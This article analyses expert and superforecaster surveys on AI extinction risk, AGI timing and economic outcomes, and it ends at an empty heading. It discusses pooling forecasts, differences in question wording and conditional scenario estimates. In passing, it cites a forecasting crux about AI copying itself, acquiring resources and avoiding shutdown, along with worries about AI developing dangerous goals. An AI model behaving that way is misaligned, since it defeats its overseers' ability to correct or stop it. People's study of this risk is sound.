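Before any discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' view.

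It is unclear how much of the experts' change came from persuasion. Karger says news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured them. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the final median also comes from a different group of people. Karger doubts that this affected the final figures much, because few of those who stayed changed their minds, but agrees that it makes the change between stages hard to measure.

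The quality of debate varied as well. In one exchange, an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. One participant later doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics, and another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. The institute has since moved towards surveys without debate, including those of its later expert panel on AI.

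In theory, the disagreement should not have lasted. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs must have the same final probabilities if they all know one another's and know that everyone knows them. The paper adds that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

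Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. This doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong about the danger. The institute also found that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that general beliefs about how fragile the world is affected both sides' forecasts.

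The groups' lasting disagreement weakens the case for a single pooled figure. They had months to exchange evidence and still differed by a factor of eight, so the members of at least one group probably share a large error. The mean of the two medians is 1.7% and the geometric mean of the odds is 1.1%, but nothing in the tournament shows that the truth lies between the medians, 0.38% and 3%. Pooling all the individuals would not help either, because with 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the overall median would mostly reflect how many of each the organisers recruited.

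Another option is to give more weight to people who predicted others' answers well. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts, less than a threefold gap. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute does not know whether people with good scores are also more accurate over many decades. Short-range results have not settled the matter either, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

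Karger recommends running any calculation with both groups' figures and checking whether the decision changes. For example, Matt Clancy's study of the returns to scientific research reached very different results depending on which group's forecasts it used. The choice doesn't always matter, though. When participants divided an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

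### How much of the gap comes from timing

The superforecasters might have been less worried simply because they expected advanced AI later. In a companion post on timing, Hadshar reports several questions that help test this, including some from a post-tournament survey of participants.

| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI, with 90% interval | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
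| Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (same people, in the tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 3% | 7% |

The definitions differ a lot. "Advanced AI" meant one system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game quickly. In the later survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Readers can't tell from the 0.38% alone which kind of AI the superforecasters had in mind.

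The later survey allows a rough calculation, using the medians as if each group were one person:

Superforecasters: 13% × 1% = 0.13%

AI experts: 20% × 6% = 1.2%

The experts' product is about nine times the superforecasters', and the superforecasters' expectation of later arrival explains only a small part of that gap. The experts' timing forecast is about 1.5 times as high, while their estimate of the danger is six times as high. If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 20% timing forecast and kept their own 1% estimate of the danger, their product would have risen only to 0.2%.

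The answers about Bostrom lead to a similar conclusion. If AI could cause extinction by 2100 only after Bostrom had declared that AGI existed, the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply an extinction risk of about 0.5% (0.38/0.748) given AGI by then. The experts' 3% would imply about 3.4%. This adjustment narrows the gap between the groups from eightfold to nearly sevenfold. However, only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom.

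How long AGI would take to cause extinction seems to matter more. When the later survey extended the deadline from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%, which narrowed the gap from sixfold to a little over twofold. Many superforecasters may have thought that AGI could cause extinction, but would take longer than about 30 years to do it. The tournament's answers fit this explanation. The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

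The conditional answers may include extinction from causes other than AI, because the institute's later survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" given AGI without specifying that AI had to cause it. The superforecasters' answer of 1% is no higher than their median for extinction from any cause in the main tournament. Hadshar writes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI risk when they assume AGI by 2070, but some of that increase may come from counting nuclear war and pandemics.

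Small samples also made one explanation look stronger than it was. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups differed sharply on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, and he saw this as a key reason for the groups' different views of the risk. The median probability was about 3% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. But only five AI experts had answered, and when 23 answered the same question in the later survey, their median was 5%.

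### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. The AI figure falls between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts, and both groups had spent months on the subject.

The institute then went back to the same people, showed them ten examples of known odds, and asked them to estimate the odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

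This effect is much larger than any disagreement between experts and superforecasters or between pooling rules. But the lower answers are not necessarily better. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In a follow-up, it removed the lowest odds from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining option. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

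Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the odds for lightning, Rodriguez changed this to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But a forecast of extinction from AI can't be checked against a known frequency.

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in those groups, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament partly supports this. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were clearly willing to give tiny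 numbers when they thought them right. The AI experts' median on the same question was also low, at 0.02%.

A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be large. If the "1 in X" wording lowered experts' answers by a factor of 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' current figure. Until someone tests this, the tournament's percentages are better evidence of who is more worried than of the exact level of risk.

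### Pairing worried and sceptical forecasters

The most obvious objection to the tournament was that participants had too many topics to cover and did not engage deeply enough with AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 and published it in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the findings.

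The study had 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, and 11 "sceptics", of whom nine were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two sides read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

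This time the question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which covered both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

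Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to engage, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. People in this kind of project also often fail to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers from other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

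Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their risk estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. If it did not happen, the concerned group would become less worried. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

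They found more support for the other two explanations, that the groups had different expectations about the long run and that they had different views of the world in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

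Sceptics and the concerned gave similar chances that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of arrival gives a risk, if such AI arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Doubts about whether such AI would arrive this century therefore explain almost none of the gap between their risk estimates. But the groups disagreed about the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 for sceptics and 2045 for the concerned.

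The sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. That is plausible, but this comparison used both a longer period and a broader set of outcomes, including the death of half of humanity and very low human well-being. Some sceptics may have expected a miserable future rather than a later extinction.

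Averaging the two groups' median forecasts for 2100 gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure estimates what experts in general think, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed. An average also wouldn't help with the practical question that divided the groups, which is how soon safeguards are needed. People who expect AI to take over in 2045 have to find safeguards within about two decades, while those who expect it in 2450 can leave much of the work to later generations, even if both groups see a similar eventual danger.

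## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel on when AGI will arrive

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began sending forecasting questions about once a month to the same group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, and its first three rounds, called waves.

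The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included questions about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the chance reaches 50% some time after 2050.

### Who is on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts surveyed only authors of AI research. It invited highly cited researchers, economists who study new technology, contributors to leading AI models and think-tank staff. It also asked these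 invitees to suggest others, including two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

The broader mix of experts seems to have had little effect on the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four kinds of expert, and few were statistically significant.

About 4,000 people were on the institute's lists, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 experts presumably joined by other routes, such as recommendations. The 7% response rate is about half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the panel requires much more work. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts can earn $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

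About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those on the original invitation list, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, adjusting the weight of each person's answers until the panel matches the list on age, experience, lab affiliation and several other characteristics. They also give the four kinds of expert equal weight. These corrections hardly change the results, so the high share of people with ties to effective altruism does not explain the forecasts. But raking can't correct for differences within each group, which would matter if people who expect little from AI were less willing to answer questions about it every month.

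### Why ask the same people again

When each survey draws a new sample, the average may change because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 had this problem, because the second covered more conferences and far fewer of its respondents quit partway through. With a panel, an analyst can subtract each person's first answer from their second, so lasting differences between people cancel out.

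Surveying the same people each time also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and each survey has 200 respondents. With two fresh samples, the standard error of the change in the average is 30 × √(2/200), or 3 points. If the same 200 people answer twice, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 3 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 1.3 points. A real shift of 3 points would then be more than twice the standard error, but with fresh samples it would only equal the standard error and be hard to distinguish from chance.

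Repeated answers from the same people also show individual changes that an average can hide. A group's average can stay the same because nobody changed their mind, or because half the members raised their answers and half lowered them.

Panels have their own weaknesses. People drop out, and the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. Members can also compare their forecasts with the published results, so some may move their forecasts towards the panel's median without learning anything new about AI.

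### The AGI forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers to a two-part question. Panel members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then assumed that this will happen and forecast the year. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

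- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post gives a different definition: a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". An AI accountant that was better than 95% of human accountants, but not the best, would meet the longer definition's standard of performance but not the footnote's. But the footnote sets no limit on cost. The longer definition accompanies the results, so it is probably the one that panel members saw.

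Given that the panel does recognise AGI before 2100, the median expert put a 25% chance on this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives an unconditional curve:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

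The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the 50% point at about 2057. The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and readers could easily mistake 2050 for the year when the overall chance reaches 50%. The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance is about 40% by 2047.

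These products are approximate because the median chance of AGI and the median date can come from different people. Multiplying medians works when the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, since the same person is then the median on both questions. That seems likely here, so 40% is probably close.

The range from 2039 to 2065 is also narrower than the full spread of opinion. By the panel's usual method, 2039 is the median of the years by which experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, and 2065 is the median for a 75% chance. The range therefore reflects how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much experts disagree.

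Murphy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%. When they pooled everyone's full forecasts by averaging the probabilities, the range widened to 7–35%. Across all questions of this kind, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI answers are similar, a pooled range would start before 2039 and end after 2065.

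The forecast is about when the panel will agree that AGI exists. Members might take years to accept that a system qualifies, or a majority might accept one too early. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. The panel's superforecasters give about a 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2047. The two forecasts have different judges and many different forecasters, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from people changing their minds.

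The panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2050 falls between the 2023 AI Impacts figures of 50% for HLMI by 2047 and about 20% for the full automation of labor by 2051. But the panel's AGI does not have to do physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person, so it should be easier to achieve than HLMI. The panel's experts therefore appear more cautious than the AI researchers who answered the HLMI question, even though they answered more than two years later.

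### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do reliably and at a reasonable cost, whether or not people have adopted it. Some of the details were:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of 8-hour jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
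| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Rapid but incremental advances | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

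The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The middle half of their answers for rapid progress ran from 10% to 30%. The average answer for rapid progress was 14% among superforecasters and 26% among the public. The institute used means instead of its usual medians so that the three shares would add up to 100%.

The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, so these figures are not probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

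### The dispute over the wording

When Murphy and colleagues released their results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Later that month, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election. By 2 December, the institute had corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

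The difference can be large. A person's expected share for the rapid scenario combines three beliefs:

Expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is not

Suppose Ann gives rapid progress a 5% chance but thinks the panel is easily impressed. She expects 80% of members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress is not. Her answer is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. Ben gives rapid progress a 35% chance and expects shares of 60% and 3%. His answer is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 3%, which is also about 23%.

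An analyst who sees only the two answers cannot tell that Ben considers rapid progress seven times as likely as Ann does. If both thought rapid progress had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, Ann's forecast for rapid progress ending in catastrophe would be 0.5% and Ben's would be 3.5%. An analyst who treated the 23% as the probability of rapid progress would get 2.3% for both.

A person's forecast of the share of the panel choosing "rapid" equals their probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when they expect the whole panel to agree and be right. The share will then be either 100% or 0%, and someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 23%, because the institute's scoring rule penalises the square of the error. Under that rule, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

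Bouchard missed this in a second example, about the share of volcanologists who will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. Bouchard says someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 100%, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. The institute's original reading would therefore work fairly well for a volcano, because experts would hardly disagree about whether it had erupted. They are much more likely to disagree about which bundle of novels, robots and software best matches the state of AI.

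The calculation also assumes that panel members understood the question and knew how to answer it to get the best score. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because people interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted shares with personal probabilities, and correcting the report's wording could not separate them.

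One of the report's authors, speaking personally rather than for the institute, defended the question in a reply to Bouchard. The author argued that asking what the panel will conclude makes it possible to reward accurate answers, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The author added that the survey has many other questions, some of which cover a wider range of futures.

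These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answers are still not probabilities. The institute could have asked for each person's own probabilities as well. It evidently did not require every question to have a checkable answer, because the same wave included a question about AI's importance that it called "inherently subjective" and does not plan to score.

Bouchard had first objected that even the slow scenario includes considerable progress, so people who expected AI to stall had no option that described their view, and the list may have shifted their answers toward faster progress. The author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached that level. The 28% therefore includes everything from stagnation to steady improvement. Testing whether the list influenced people's answers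 would require giving some of them a different set of scenarios. The institute plans experiments with question wording, though not necessarily on this question.

The first wave does not provide a probability for each speed of progress, and this affects later waves too. An analyst needs those probabilities to combine forecasts for different speeds into one overall figure. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about harms, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and about benefits, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

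### How important AI will be by 2040

The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. Panel members divided 100% among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their impact on society. The first-wave question offered only levels 5 to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event as momentous as the rise of humans.

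Each person's answers give an expected level for AI in 2040. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 9, for instance, has an expected level of 8. Among people who answered both times, the averages were:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended close to where the experts had started. The institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters across the two waves. It reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Large downward revisions were almost as common as large upward ones, which surveying different people in each wave could not have shown.

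Views on which level was most likely changed more clearly. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7, chosen by 38%, to level 8, chosen by 43% in 2026.

Averaging the levels gives little weight to the most extreme possibilities, because the scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, someone who thought levels 7 and 9 were equally likely would have an expected level of 8, but the expected impact would correspond to about level 8.7.

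The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad, so the increase does not show that people became more hopeful or more worried. The deadline stayed at 2040, and people may expect a larger impact by then because they expect powerful AI sooner, which makes the increase indirect evidence about timing. The institute has not published earlier answers to the AGI question, so a direct comparison will have to wait until it asks again.

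The importance forecast also shows a limit of using AGI as the milestone. In spring 2026 the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance, but gave only about a 20% chance that the panel would recognise AGI by 2039. At least about 15 of those 35 percentage points would therefore have to come from futures without AGI by then. The comparison is rough because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, but many experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution before most of the panel would call it AGI. A combined forecast that counts good and bad outcomes only after AGI arrives would leave those futures out.

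## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel on good and bad outcomes at different speeds of progress

In two surveys between May and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast harms and benefits separately for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

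The Müller and Bostrom survey and the AI Impacts survey each asked for only one outcome forecast, so anyone combining it with a timing forecast had to assume that the danger is the same whenever advanced AI arrives. The panel's experts think the speed of progress makes a large difference to the danger, and their answers quantify that difference.

With a forecast for each scenario, the overall risk is a weighted sum:

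P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

But the scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030. A future that counts as slow could still reach AGI in 2045, and the 2% includes any catastrophe that follows. The answers therefore show how the danger depends on progress through 2030, which is not quite the same as how it depends on when HLMI arrives.

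The Forecasting Research Institute had already used conditional questions in a 2025 study of biological risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities.

### Harms

"Catastrophe" has much the same meaning here as in the 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI-caused catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
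|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In both scenarios, half of the risk up to 2100 falls before 2050. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

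Experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, then took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If dividing the median AI risk by AI's median share gives roughly the median total under slow progress, as it does under rapid progress, that total is about 7% (2%/0.3). Causes other than AI would then account for about 5 percentage points in either scenario.

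This split depends on how people assign blame. Some experts wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. A war started with AI-designed weapons might count as an AI catastrophe for the first group but not for the second.

The panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For experts, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 (half of 62%). They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

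Superforecasters were slightly more worried than AI experts on this question, although they were much less worried about catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament. The two surveys are four years apart and had different participants, but the comparison suggests that superforecasters are more skeptical about how bad an AI disaster would get than about whether one will happen.

The forecasts about democracy are harder to interpret. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the other eight will have joined them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will have. Without assuming any scenario, the median expert expected the total number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay at about two.

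The overall forecast is a median count, and a median of two is compatible with, say, a 20% chance of four or more authoritarian states. The 25% chance under rapid progress is therefore not necessarily a rise from zero. To measure how much rapid progress adds, an analyst would also need the probability of four or more under slow progress.

### Benefits

The next survey, in June and July 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness. The Forecasting Research Institute again reports medians:

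| Median expert forecast | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Deaths from the three diseases would fall by about a third even under slow progress, and by 80% under rapid progress. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would lower these death rates much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep them high. Several thought AI could help more by reducing poverty. Many expected gains in life expectancy to go disproportionately to people with higher incomes.

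Under rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. Developing economies were expected to grow by close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

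None of this raised the forecasts of happiness much. When people around the world rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of progress. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved this average. Some also doubted that the new wealth would be widely shared, or worried about a "crisis in human purpose".

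### Economic forecasts for each scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses the same three scenarios and gives more detailed forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it.

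The economists' median forecasts for the United States around 2050 were:

| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $93,175 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

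The economists expected rapid progress to make the typical household richer, but also to reduce the share of adults who work and the share of output that goes to workers. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 75% in their overall forecast and 71% in 2023. These changes are large, but all have precedents in American history. The economists expected annual growth far below the 30% that some writers consider possible.

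The choice of experts matters more here than it did for dates. The median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among the AI professionals. When LEAP members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the economists among them gave 4.0% and the computer scientists 5.5%.

Because respondents gave overall forecasts as well as one for each scenario, the survey shows how well a weighted sum works. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for the years up to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%:

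0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

This matches their direct answer of 2.5%. The same calculation for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 gives 57.6%, within one percentage point of the direct answer.

Individuals were less consistent than the medians suggest. A person's overall forecast should lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked experts who broke this rule to check their answers, and dropped any that still broke it. For growth up to 2030, this left 66 of the 69 economists but only 295 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise their answers.

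### The overall risk of catastrophe

The panel's own weights come from the summer of 2025, when the average expert predicted that 28% of panel members would choose the slow scenario, 49% the moderate one and 23% the rapid one. The institute's summary of the harm forecasts has no catastrophe figure for moderate progress, so call it m. The chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 2.86% + 0.49m

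If moderate progress is no more dangerous than slow progress, m is 2% and the total is about 3.8%. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, m is 10% and the total is about 7.8%.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, helps narrow the range. It cites the same survey for expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, which are presumably overall forecasts because it names no scenario. For 2050, the weighted sum of 1.43% + 0.49m equals 2% when m is about 1.2%. For 2030, the sum of 0.25% + 0.49m equals 0.3% when m is about 0.1%. Both values of m are close to the slow-progress forecasts, which are 1% for 2050 and 0.08% for 2030. If m is also close to the slow-progress forecast for 2100, the overall risk by that year is about 4%.

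That estimate is rough because a published 2% could have been rounded from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%, and because the typical expert may give rapid progress less than a 23% chance. With the economists' weights from the Chicago Fed paper, a total of 2% by 2050 would make m about 1.9%, noticeably above the slow-progress figure.

The rapid scenario contributes 2.3 percentage points (0.23 × 10%) to the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. This is the combined probability that AI progress is rapid by 2030 and that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. If the total risk is 4%, more than half of it comes from a scenario with a 23% chance of happening. A funder who accepted these figures would have a good reason to support work that could produce results within a few years.

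### Problems with the weights and the medians

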